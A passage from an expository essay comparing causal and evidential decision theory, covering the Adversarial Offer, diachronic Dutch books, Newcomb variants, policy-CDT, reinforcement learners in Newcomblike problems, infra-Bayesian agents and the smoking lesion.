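Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of the sale, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, that spreads the offers over several days and makes the buyer's loss certain.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, with an accuracy of 0.75. On Tuesday she will offer the boxes on the usual terms. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will cancel Tuesday's sale. She doesn't try to predict whether he will accept. He knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

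A buyer who follows CDT knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if offered one, though he may not know which. On Monday he expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents on average, and the fee to avoid the offer is only 20 cents. So he pays, and ends up 20 cents poorer whatever the seller predicted. If he had refused on Monday and bought nothing on Tuesday, he would have lost nothing. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers over time that leads an agent to a guaranteed loss.

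The seller charges the fee before the sale because a simpler scheme, selling him a box and then letting him return it for a small fee, fails if he foresees the return. He always regrets the purchase, so he would pay to return the box. If he knows this in advance, he sees that buying will only lose him the fee, and he doesn't buy. When the fee comes first, the seller can charge anything up to what he expects to lose on Tuesday, which is 25 cents here and would be 70 cents if she were right 90 percent of the time.

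### The same purchase on Monday and on Tuesday

By Tuesday, the same buyer would value the better box at 50 cents or more after subtracting its price. His credences need not have changed at all. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and that the seller's mistakes always consist in naming the other one. On Monday he considers four cases:

| What he will buy | What she predicted | Credence | His gain |
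|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | 0.375 | −$1 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | 0.125 | $2 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | 0.125 | $2 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | 0.375 | −$1 |

On Monday he is intervening only on whether he pays the fee, so the link between his character and Tuesday's purchase stays in place, and the purchase averages −$0.25. On Tuesday he intervenes on the purchase itself, which cuts the link. Under CDT he then evaluates box 1 using his total credence in each prediction, which is one half, and the box comes out at +$0.50.

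Monday's forecast is the one any outside observer would make. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents. A buyer who followed CDT on Monday but knew he would follow EDT on Tuesday would expect to buy nothing, so he would not pay the 20 cents. Whether he pays depends on the rule he will use on Tuesday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer blame that rule for the loss.

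### Other changes of mind

CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, and most decision theorists don't hold this against it. Before the predictor has examined the player, CDT recommends committing to one box, but after the examination it recommends taking both. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.75 and the prizes are the usual ones, CDT implies that she should be willing to pay up to $499,000 beforehand for the commitment. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that she should commit herself beforehand if she can, which would mean turning her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan.

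EDT changes its advice in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Before the player looks, a commitment to one box is evidence that the million is there, so EDT favours it. Once she has seen the boxes' contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and EDT recommends taking both. Oesterheld and Conitzer think an evidentialist would be hypocritical to criticise CDT for changing its advice in Newcomb's problem.

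An agent that follows EDT will also pay to avoid a choice it expects to make later. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a contestant who may take one of two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. The second box always holds $10 more than the first. The first holds $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected her to take it, and nothing otherwise. EDT values the first box at $90 and the second at $20. Oliver can see inside the boxes and wants to tell her what they hold. But she knows that she would then take the second box, which she expects to be worth only $20. So she would rather let the producers take $60 from him to keep him quiet, since she could then take the first box and expect him to end up with $30. Whatever the boxes hold, Oliver would have been $70 better off if she had listened to him and taken the second box.

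Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some event explains the agent's change of view in cases like Newcomb's problem and the transparent boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the examination ends the player's causal influence over the box. When the boxes are transparent, looking inside ends the evidential connection between her choice and the contents. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer learns nothing new. A buyer who follows CDT values the purchase differently on Tuesday only because he is now choosing whether to make it.

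A causalist could answer that this change is important, because he controls the purchase on Tuesday and didn't on Monday. But he now expects to find more in the box he buys, even though he still has no control over what the boxes contain.

In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, both ways of looking at a purchase are part of one decision. A brain scan that is 99 percent accurate has predicted which of two boxes a contestant will end up taking, and the other box holds $1 million. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and then take a box. Accepting the money affects neither the contents nor which box she ends up with. CDT treats the delayed choice as an event that the scan has probably predicted, so it values delaying at 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. It values the better box at about $500,000 or more if she chooses immediately, so a contestant who follows CDT turns down the $1,000.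 But contestants who choose immediately win $10,000 on average, and those who delay win $11,000. Ahmed regards this as a refutation of CDT. He points out that two-boxers defend taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem on the same grounds, that taking it makes no difference to whether the player gets the million.

### Is the fee only a precaution?

Schwarz replies that CDT, as he understands it, never permits anyone to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer evaluates the boxes with the credences he had before deliberating. Schwarz instead requires an option to have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the buyer knows what he is choosing. None of the buyer's options is ratifiable, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, unlike a buyer who follows EDT, and so has no reason to pay the fee.

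Even indecision isn't stable if the seller can foresee how it will end. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, and if so, there is no reason to pay the fee. He can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance on Tuesday's choice. On that view, a buyer who expects to take a box would be sensible to pay 20 cents on Monday, just as someone who expects to overspend might leave his bank card at home. But he would be protecting himself against his own mistake, since CDT never recommended buying.

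This reply shows that Schwarz's version of CDT doesn't recommend a guaranteed loss, but it leaves a predictable buyer without advice on Tuesday. CDT's critics share the intuition that he should decline, but the formula doesn't support it, because both boxes look like good purchases to someone who is sure he will decline. In a comment under *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz suggests that "some subpersonal process" may end the indecision, so that the agent performs an act without having chosen it. If that process results in one of the options the buyer was still considering, he will buy a box. A buyer who knows this about himself still has a reason to pay on Monday.

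Schwarz could give a similar reply to another guaranteed loss, which the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. It resembles the ticket that the man in Damascus buys and then sells back for a cent. As he picks a city, he can buy a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. Undecided between the cities, he values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it. Once he has picked a city, a bookmaker offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now expects to die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies. Unlike the buyer who could return his box, he takes the first bet even if he foresees the second deal, because the bookmaker will offer it whether or not he takes the first. On Schwarz's version of CDT he wouldn't take the first bet, because once he knew which city he was choosing, he would consider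 the bet almost worthless.

Demski concludes that CDT and EDT must agree about the value of any act the agent has some chance of taking. A commenter objected that adding a bet can change what an act is evidence for. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had disturbed its workings. A bookmaker who makes that path profitable also makes it a sensible choice, so taking it is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski proposed much smaller bets in reply, but these also shrink the guaranteed loss, to less than a millionth of a unit in his example.

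### Paying to swap boxes

Schwarz's reply to the opt-out case works because buying a box looks wrong as soon as the buyer has decided to do it. In Gallow's case, paying still looks right after the player has decided to pay. She chooses among three boxes, which a predictor has filled according to which one it predicted she would end up with. A negative amount is a debt she must pay.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
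|---|---|---|---|
| End up with A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| End up with B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| End up with C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80 percent of the time, and its errors fall equally on the other two boxes. After the player names a box, an assistant offers, for $60, to exchange it for the next one. The only exchanges allowed are A for B, B for C, and C for A.

Suppose she has named A, and let a be her credence that she will keep it. Her credence is then 0.1 + 0.7a that the predictor expected A, 0.8 − 0.7a that it expected B, and 0.1 that it expected C. CDT values her options as follows:

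Keep A: −100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

Pay and take B: 100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60

Swapping is $10 better for every value of a, so it is still better when she is certain she will swap. The calculation is the same if she starts with B or C. Even if she knows about the assistant's offer from the beginning, no first choice will stop her from paying.

On average, the box she ends up with is worth nothing, so she loses $60 a game. If the predictor is infallible, she loses $60 every time. She would also have been $60 better off if she had named B first and kept it, whatever the predictor had predicted. An EDT player keeps her first box and breaks even.

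Gallow thinks the player should pay, even though he rejects orthodox CDT. He compares her earlier and later selves to separate people who can't bind one another, and calls the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, each fisherman does best by catching more fish, whatever the others do, but they all end up poorer as a result. The player's preferences also form a cycle, since with only two boxes available she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Gallow argues that this need not be incoherent. When all three boxes are available, she has a reason to prefer A to B, because A beats C and C beats B. She no longer has this reason when the assistant takes C away. He admits that she still loses the $60.

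Schwarz agrees that losing money over a series of choices doesn't necessarily show that any of them was irrational, but he rejects the comparison with a tragedy of the commons. He thinks such a tragedy can't arise among people who care only about the total, and both of the player's selves want only to maximise her total winnings. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. With an infallible predictor, a CDT player who has named A holds a box containing a $100 debt and can exchange it for an empty one. An EDT player who has named A holds an empty box and could exchange it for one containing $100. The predictor gave the CDT player a worse box because it foresaw that she would swap.

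His objection to the commons comparison assumes that her two selves have the same beliefs as well as the same aim. Spencer has an example, based on one of Ahmed's, in which they don't. A player takes an opaque box, either alone or together with a transparent one that holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if it expected her to take both. She then bets on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If she starts out thinking the two predictions equally likely, CDT values the four combinations as follows:

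| | Value before she takes a box | Value before she bets |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, bet that it was right | −$25 | $55 |
| Opaque box, bet that it was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $35 | −$45 |

At first, taking both boxes is $10 better, however she later bets. Later, betting that the predictor was right is $30 better, whichever boxes she took. So she takes both boxes, bets on the predictor and loses $15 for certain, although another combination of choices would have paid $25 for certain. Her aim stays the same, but her credences change because her first choice is evidence about the prediction. Spencer thinks both choices are rational and concludes that a guaranteed loss over time doesn't by itself refute CDT.

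Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defends such combinations by appealing to what an agent can control. Ahmed had argued that a two-boxer who rejects an act because another would certainly pay more should also reject a sequence of acts when another sequence would certainly pay more. Schwarz answers that an agent can only make the most of her present situation and should treat her later acts like someone else's. Similarly, two people in a prisoner's dilemma would both be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

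### A guaranteed $40

Spencer's own argument against CDT relies on his Guaranteed Principle, not on the agent being exploited. In his terms, a decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows of some particular option that would yield it, and forces a sum if she knows that every option would. Under this principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. His reason is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. The principle applies only to agents who know that they will choose rationally, because someone who habitually chooses badly may have good reason to avoid a choice.

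In Spencer's Two Rooms, an agent who enters the first room gets $35. If she enters the second, she plays the Frustrater, who offers two risky boxes and an envelope containing $40. She can guarantee herself $40 in the second room by taking the envelope, so she should prefer that room. But if she follows CDT, she knows she will take a box there. If the Frustrater is almost infallible, the box will almost certainly be empty, so she enters the first room. With the less reliable predictor Spencer uses, the second room is worth $26 to her, still less than $35.

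He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box. Given what she would do in the second room, he doesn't think she is wrong to avoid it. The principle also counts against paying the seller's fee, because paying means a certain loss of 20 cents, while at Tuesday's sale the buyer can be sure of keeping all his money by buying nothing.

The conflict between the player's earlier and later selves doesn't help CDT in Two Rooms. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, then under CDT entering the second room and taking either box is worth $50, and entering it and taking the envelope is worth $40. Both of her selves agree on these values and rank every plan that includes the second room above the $35, yet she chooses the first room.

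A causalist who shares Schwarz's view could say that an agent can't follow CDT in the second room if the Frustrater can foresee how her indecision ends, because no option there is stable. Spencer assumes that she will take a box that CDT recommends, so the argument wouldn't apply to this version of the theory. But the causalist also couldn't say that she should take the envelope.

### Following an earlier plan

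If the agent could choose a whole plan before entering a room, CDT would favour one that includes the second room, and she would satisfy Spencer's principle. Spencer rejects this solution because the agent can choose only a room at that point. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT so that the agent acts as if she had chosen a plan. Under their "policy-CDT", the buyer should do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday had he been able to.

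He has four possible plans: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse both offers. Refusing both is 20 cents better than paying the fee, whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays. By the same reasoning, the player in Gallow's game doesn't pay $60 for a box she could have named at the start.

But policy-CDT doesn't tell the buyer to decline the boxes. By Monday the seller has already made her prediction, so CDT values a plan to buy a box the same as the purchase itself, and it values the better plan at 50 cents or more. So he keeps his 20 cents on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, whereas without policy-CDT he would have lost exactly 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that policy-CDT makes no difference to the one-stage sale. In Two Rooms, an agent who follows policy-CDT gives up $35 and usually opens an empty box.

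Schwarz gives an example in which an agent makes less money by following a plan than she could have made by deciding one step at a time. It is Newcomb insurance with a free coin and an infallible predictor that can't foresee how the coin will land. Under the version of CDT he prefers, the player takes one box and then bets that the predictor was right, which pays $125. She can't settle on this as a plan, because once she expects to follow it, taking two boxes and betting the other way looks better. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which pays $75 on average.

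Policy-CDT's advice also depends on when the agent is supposed to have made the plan. If the buyer could have committed himself on Saturday, before the seller made her prediction, committing to buy box 1 would have led her to expect that purchase. CDT would have valued that plan at −25 cents and buying nothing at zero, so he would decline both offers.

One rule is to use the plan he would have made just before his first decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer test this rule with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. The predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. Her first decision comes before the examination, when committing to one box would still have affected the contents, so under policy-CDT she should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would be on Saturday, and she should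 take both. Few causal decision theorists would accept that a decision about a peppermint could change how many boxes she should take.

The rule also has to specify whose decisions the plan covers. In another version of the opt-out case, the buyer's wife answers the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents so that he won't be offered the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend in this case. If each of them plans only their own choices, she still has a reason to pay, because she expects him to buy a box.

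## Repeated play and agents that learn

In Armstrong's version of the guessing game, a player who loses 1 has to choose again. The game ends only when she wins 3 or leaves.

Suppose first that she never leaves. Write q for the predictor's accuracy, which stays the same in every round whatever has happened before, and T for her expected total. With probability 1 − q she wins 3 and stops. With probability q she loses 1 and is back where she started, with T still to come:

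T = (1 − q) × 3 + q × (T − 1)

Solving for T gives

T = 3 − q/(1 − q)

The fraction is the average number of losses before her first win.

| Accuracy | Average losses before the first win | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −96 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit to the loss |

The agent's average total is the one-round average, 3 − 4q, times the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − q), where q is the predictor's accuracy. She therefore breaks even at an accuracy of 0.75, as in the single round. At an accuracy of 0.9, her average total is −0.6 × 10 = −6.

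The result depends on q being the same for every player. Suppose instead that the predictor is always right about nine players in ten and always wrong about the tenth. Its accuracy in the first round is still 0.9, but nine players in ten now keep losing for as long as they play.

### Looking ahead

Armstrong calculates that playing is worth at least 1 to a CDT agent, but he values each round as if it were the only one. A player who looks ahead knows that a loss also puts her back in the game. If she expects to keep playing against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, going back costs her another 6 on average, so a loss costs 7 in all. If she also thinks the two guesses equally likely, either word is worth

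0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2

and CDT tells her to leave. She is forecasting her own later choices here, as the buyer did on Monday when he paid to avoid Tuesday's sale.

This doesn't reliably get her out of the game. If she expects to leave after one more loss, that loss costs only 1, and playing once more is worth 1 again. She can reason the same way in the next round. Her credences can also keep her playing. If she is sure that she will say "zero", she gives "one" a 90 percent chance of winning, so saying "one" is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2 even if a loss costs 7.

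Armstrong's point is clearer if the rounds don't affect one another. Suppose the predictor offers her a single round every day for 100 days, whatever happened the day before. Declining today would not prevent any later loss, so under CDT she plays every day. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, she loses 60 on average.

### What she can learn from losing

Armstrong says that the CDT agent "can never learn" that the predictor is good at predicting her, though she can learn that it predicts other players well. This is too strong as a claim about her beliefs. Suppose she starts by treating every level of predictor accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 20 losses in a row, Bayes' theorem gives her a credence of 21/22, or about 95 percent, that the next guess will match her word. She then expects to lose about 0.8 in the next round if she plays, as a bystander would expect her to.

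But CDT doesn't use this forecast to compare the words, and the one-half bound still holds. Even after 1,000 losses, CDT still values the better word at 1 or more in a single round. She can therefore learn that she is predictable without gaining a reason to leave.

Several readers of Armstrong's post doubted that a sensible agent would behave like this. One argued that any agent who can apply Bayes' theorem would notice what was happening, that she would choose correctly if she merely supposed the predictor cheats by changing its guess after she has spoken, and that an agent who couldn't notice would be a straw man. Another thought the fault lay in the agent's model of the world and not in decision theory, which only turns that model into a choice.

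Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, answered that CDT also governs how the agent uses her picture of the world. Under CDT, she intervenes on each word instead of conditioning on it, as if nothing in her past had led her to say it. An uncharitable reading is that she believes her will is free from all prior causes. Kokotajlo preferred a more charitable reading, that she only acts as if she believed this because she thinks that is the rational way to choose. The first objector replied that this seemed even worse than believing it.

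I think Kokotajlo is right about the theory. The agent would leave if she believed that the predictor cheats, but that belief is false. She can't hold it if she has checked that the predictor sealed its guess in an envelope before she spoke. She then does worse than a player who suspects cheating, even though she knows more. Armstrong made the same point when he replied to the reader who blamed the agent's picture of the world. He wrote that CDT has an accurate map and "then breaks it", and he thought it would do better with an inaccurate map, on which its decision affects the prediction.

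### Learning a new arrow

Armstrong next proposed letting the agent learn the inaccurate causal map. *ACDT* (2020) describes an agent that begins like a CDT agent, by cutting every arrow into its decision on the causal graph. It then considers adding arrows from its decision to anything else on the graph, including guesses already made. It learns from experience which of these graphs predicts best, and uses that graph to choose as CDT would. In the guessing game, it learns after a few rounds to draw an arrow from its word to the predictor's guess, so it leaves.

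How long this takes depends on where the agent starts. Suppose it gives a credence of 1 percent to a graph in which its word influences the guess, so that the two match 90 percent of the time. It gives the other 99 percent to a graph without that arrow, in which they match half the time. Each loss is 1.8 times as likely on the first graph as on the second. If w is the agent's credence in the first graph, a round is worth

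w × (−0.6) + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − 1.6w

This becomes negative once w is above 0.625, which takes nine losses. An agent that started at 10 percent would leave after five.

The calculation leaves out a third graph, in which the agent's character causes both the word and the guess. This graph predicts the matches as well as the one with the new arrow, and it is the true graph of the game as described. If the agent could keep it as a candidate, the agent's losses would give it no reason to prefer the new arrow. The method succeeds because the agent cuts the arrows into its decision before it compares the graphs. Armstrong admits that the method is a hack, but he argues that cutting those arrows was just as gratuitous as adding new ones. He also admits that the agent is slow and needs many examples. In the comments, one reader didn't see why causal structure should be so flexible, and another worried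 that an agent that knows about ordinary causes might waste much time searching for the mechanism connecting its word to the guess.

A different theory of causation might justify the arrow. In *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022), Raghavan distinguishes two readings of CDT. On the usual reading, which Raghavan calls temporal CDT, causes are physical processes ordered in time. On the other, which comes from work on causal graphs, causal claims describe constraints on the sources of variation in a system. The paper's example is a bandit problem, in which an agent has to learn the payoffs of different actions by trying them. An adversary can trick an agent that follows temporal CDT into choosing worse actions. Raghavan proposes an axiom that determines which way the arrows point in a decision problem, taking the agent's perspective into account. The resulting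 structural CDT avoids the trap and does better than temporal CDT in a series of standard problems.

In the guessing game, if causes must come before their effects, there can be no arrow from today's word to yesterday's guess. If causation is instead defined by variation, there may be one, since from the player's perspective the guess varies with her choice. She would then have a reason to draw the arrow before losing any rounds. Lewis would probably have said that this changes the ordinary meaning of "cause", on which the case for two-boxing relies.

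### Learning from reward alone

Many artificial agents learn without any causal graph. They try actions, keep a running estimate of the reward from each, and come to favor those with the highest estimates. They have no decision theory built in, so they might seem to avoid CDT's problems.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how reinforcement learning agents behave when something in the environment can predict them. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that rewards depend on the agent's situation and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day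 it is. This experiment may well favor careful driving. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they start cutting them off, and careful driving works less well than it did in the experiment.

Newcomb's problem works in the same way. In their version, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability as the agent takes only that box. Call this probability x. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5:

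One box: 10x

Two boxes: 10x + 5

The agent's overall average payoff is 5 + 5x, so its best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever x is, the agent finds that two-boxing pays 5 more, so it moves towards two-boxing, x falls, and it ends up with 5. By trying actions at random, the agent measures what each one pays while the prediction stays fixed, which is the quantity CDT calculates.

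Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is among the best available given that it has that policy. The proof assumes that, in the long run, the agent almost always chooses an action whose estimated value is highest or nearly so. It also assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, which several standard learning methods ensure when payoffs vary continuously with the policy and the agent never stops trying every action. Under these assumptions, if another action were better than one the agent was taking, the agent would eventually discover this and change its policy.

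If the agent eventually stops trying some of its actions, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes have equal payoffs. An action it has abandoned may have a higher payoff. Always taking one box meets this weaker condition, so an agent that stopped trying two boxes early enough could settle on one box and keep earning 10.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor can predict. Bell and colleagues assume that it knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee which action will come up. If it could predict the action itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent was experimenting, the problem would become an ordinary learning problem. In Armstrong's game, each word would then have an average payoff of −0.6 at an accuracy of 0.9. A learner would discover this and leave, as EDT recommends, without knowing that its choices had been predicted.

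### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists when payoffs vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common learner, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated payoff except in a small share of random trials. It never chooses evenly between the two cities, so it can't settle on a policy if it keeps exploring.

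A softmax learner can choose evenly, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. As its "temperature" falls, it favors the best action more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo still pays 5 if Death is there. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the two cities pay

Aleppo: 5a + 10 × (1 − a) = 10 − 5a

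Damascus: 10a

They are equal when a is two thirds. This is also the best policy, and it earns about 6.7. In at least 20,000 runs at each cooling rate, the learners reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

A softmax learner that cools slowly can still fail to settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, its experience tends to push it away. They prove that a learner in this game almost surely never settles if it keeps exploring, updates its estimates at the same rate for every action, and meets a technical condition that slowly cooling softmax learners can satisfy.

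A more familiar example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who throws each sign with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0, and a loss −10. A learner that always throws rock draws every round and averages 0. But it finds that paper would beat rock, so it switches, and then finds that scissors would beat paper. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of all three, which wins and loses a third of the time each and so averages −3. In five runs with each type of learner, neither type appeared to settle, and the epsilon-greedy learners switched throws at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither type can settle in this game, but they haven't proved it.

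### The seller meets a learner

Bell and colleagues don't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but their theorem applies to a version in which the seller knows the learner's probabilities. Suppose she draws her prediction from those probabilities and puts $3 in each box she hasn't predicted. Let b be the probability with which the learner buys box 1. That box is empty with probability b, so after subtracting the price it pays

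2 × (1 − b) − 1 × b = 2 − 3b

The same formula holds for box 2. If the learner nearly always declines, the seller nearly always fills both boxes, and the learner gains $2 on the rare occasions when it buys one as an experiment. Declining pays nothing, so the learner starts to buy. Declining therefore isn't ratifiable, and a learner that meets the theorem's conditions can't settle on it.

The only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, which earns 50 cents a round. A softmax learner that settled on it would make a profit, because a seller who knows only its odds can't tell which box it will buy. It could earn more by declining a third of the time and buying each box a third of the time. Each purchase would then gain $1 on average, which comes to 67 cents a round once the declined rounds are counted. But this policy isn't ratifiable. As long as buying gains $1 on average and declining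 gains nothing, the learner will buy more and more often.

An epsilon-greedy learner can't buy the boxes evenly, so it keeps switching between declining and buying. Suppose it experiments once in 100 rounds and estimates each option's value by its average payoff so far. While it is declining, an experimental purchase gains $2 and raises its estimate for that box above zero. It then buys that box deliberately, but the seller now expects this and leaves the box empty. After about two losses of $1, the estimate is back to zero or below and the learner declines again. In 1,000 rounds it makes about ten experimental purchases and about 20 deliberate ones, and it roughly breaks even. It avoids a CDT buyer's expected loss of 25 cents per purchase, even though it keeps returning to buying.

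If a learning agent stops experimenting after a run of empty boxes, it will decline every later offer. It then behaves as CDT's critics recommend, but only because it never finds out that the seller is now filling both boxes.

### Valuing whole policies

Bell and colleagues suggest that future learners might estimate the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this. It relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be too simple to describe their world. The agent averages over its hypotheses as usual where it has good grounds for probabilities. Where it has none, it keeps a set of unweighted hypotheses and values each policy by how it does under the hypothesis that is worst for that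 policy. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case, much as the buyer with a range of credences did.

Each hypothesis combines a probability distribution over what the agent might observe, a scale factor and an added constant. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their contribution to the constant instead of discarding it. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with the plan it preferred at the start. With a single hypothesis and no unweighted alternatives, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning, and in four test games the agent's results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

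Aryal and colleagues tried the agent on a Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent one holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking one box, p, and predicts one box with probability

(2α − 1) × p + (1 − α)

where α is its accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking two is worth $2. One box is better whenever α is above 0.55, and in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes the agent consistently switched at that point.

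EDT also switches at a threshold of 0.55 when one prize is ten times the other. The experiment can't support Aryal and colleagues' claim that their agent takes one box for the correct reason while EDT misrepresents the causal structure, because both make the same choices. The agent's designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for its caution to act on. It took one box because its designers had let the prediction depend on the policy it was evaluating.

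An agent built this way would also leave Armstrong's game, because at an accuracy of 0.9 a policy of always saying "zero" is worth −0.6 and leaving is worth 0. If the agent can randomise, though, it will toss a coin to choose between the words, which is worth 1 against a predictor that knows only the odds of each word.

The worst-case rule mattered in another experiment, which had no predictor. A slot machine had two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent left that probability unspecified. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, which is how far an agent fell short of the best policy for someone who knew which world the agent was in. The Bayesian results here are for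 agents that always took the arm they currently rated best.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent when its starting belief was badly mistaken, but in mostly safe worlds the cautious agent had about 100 times as much regret as a well-informed Bayesian agent.

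It can also prevent learning altogether. In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would have kept doing so however often the first arm gave more. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later. So far their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and games with a single repeated situation. They haven't tested whether it could discover an unknown predictor from its own losses.

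## The smoking lesion and the case against conditioning

Conditioning on one's own act is the simplest way to stay out of the predictor's games. In the Adversarial Offer, EDT needs two lines of arithmetic to decline:

Buy either box: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Decline: $0

The buyer needs no coin, no range of credences and no plan made the day before. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, even people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have criticized EDT for recommending irrational choices in other problems. One objection is that its recommendation changes when both boxes are transparent, but the best-known objection is about a decision whether to smoke.

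### A harmless habit and a harmful gene

In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless. A gene (the "lesion") makes people want to smoke and also gives many of them cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking and wonders whether to do it. Let smoking be worth 1 to her and cancer −1,000, the amounts in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023). Suppose also that half of all people smoke, half carry the gene, and half of the carriers get cancer, while nobody else does. The probabilities might then be:

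| | Probability of the gene | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Non-smokers | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If Susan conditions on her act, the options come to:

Smoke: 1 − 0.37 × 1,000 = −369

Abstain: −0.13 × 1,000 = −130

If she intervenes, her chance of carrying the gene stays the same whatever she does. Call it q. Half of the carriers get cancer, so CDT gives:

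Smoke: 1 − 500q

Abstain: −500q

Smoking is better by 1 for every value of q. Applied in this simple way, EDT implies that she should give up the pleasure of smoking, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the disease.

Neal knows of nobody who thinks Susan should abstain. In his version of the one-boxers' taunt, a non-smoker asks a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so smart, and she replies that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Most people find this reply convincing, but far fewer are convinced when two-boxers say much the same about their empty box.

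### The same diagram

```
     Smoking lesion                 Adversarial Offer

          gene                          character
         /    \                         /       \
        v      v                       v         v
     cancer   smoking             prediction   purchase
         \    /                         \       /
          v  v                           v     v
         utility                          payoff
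```

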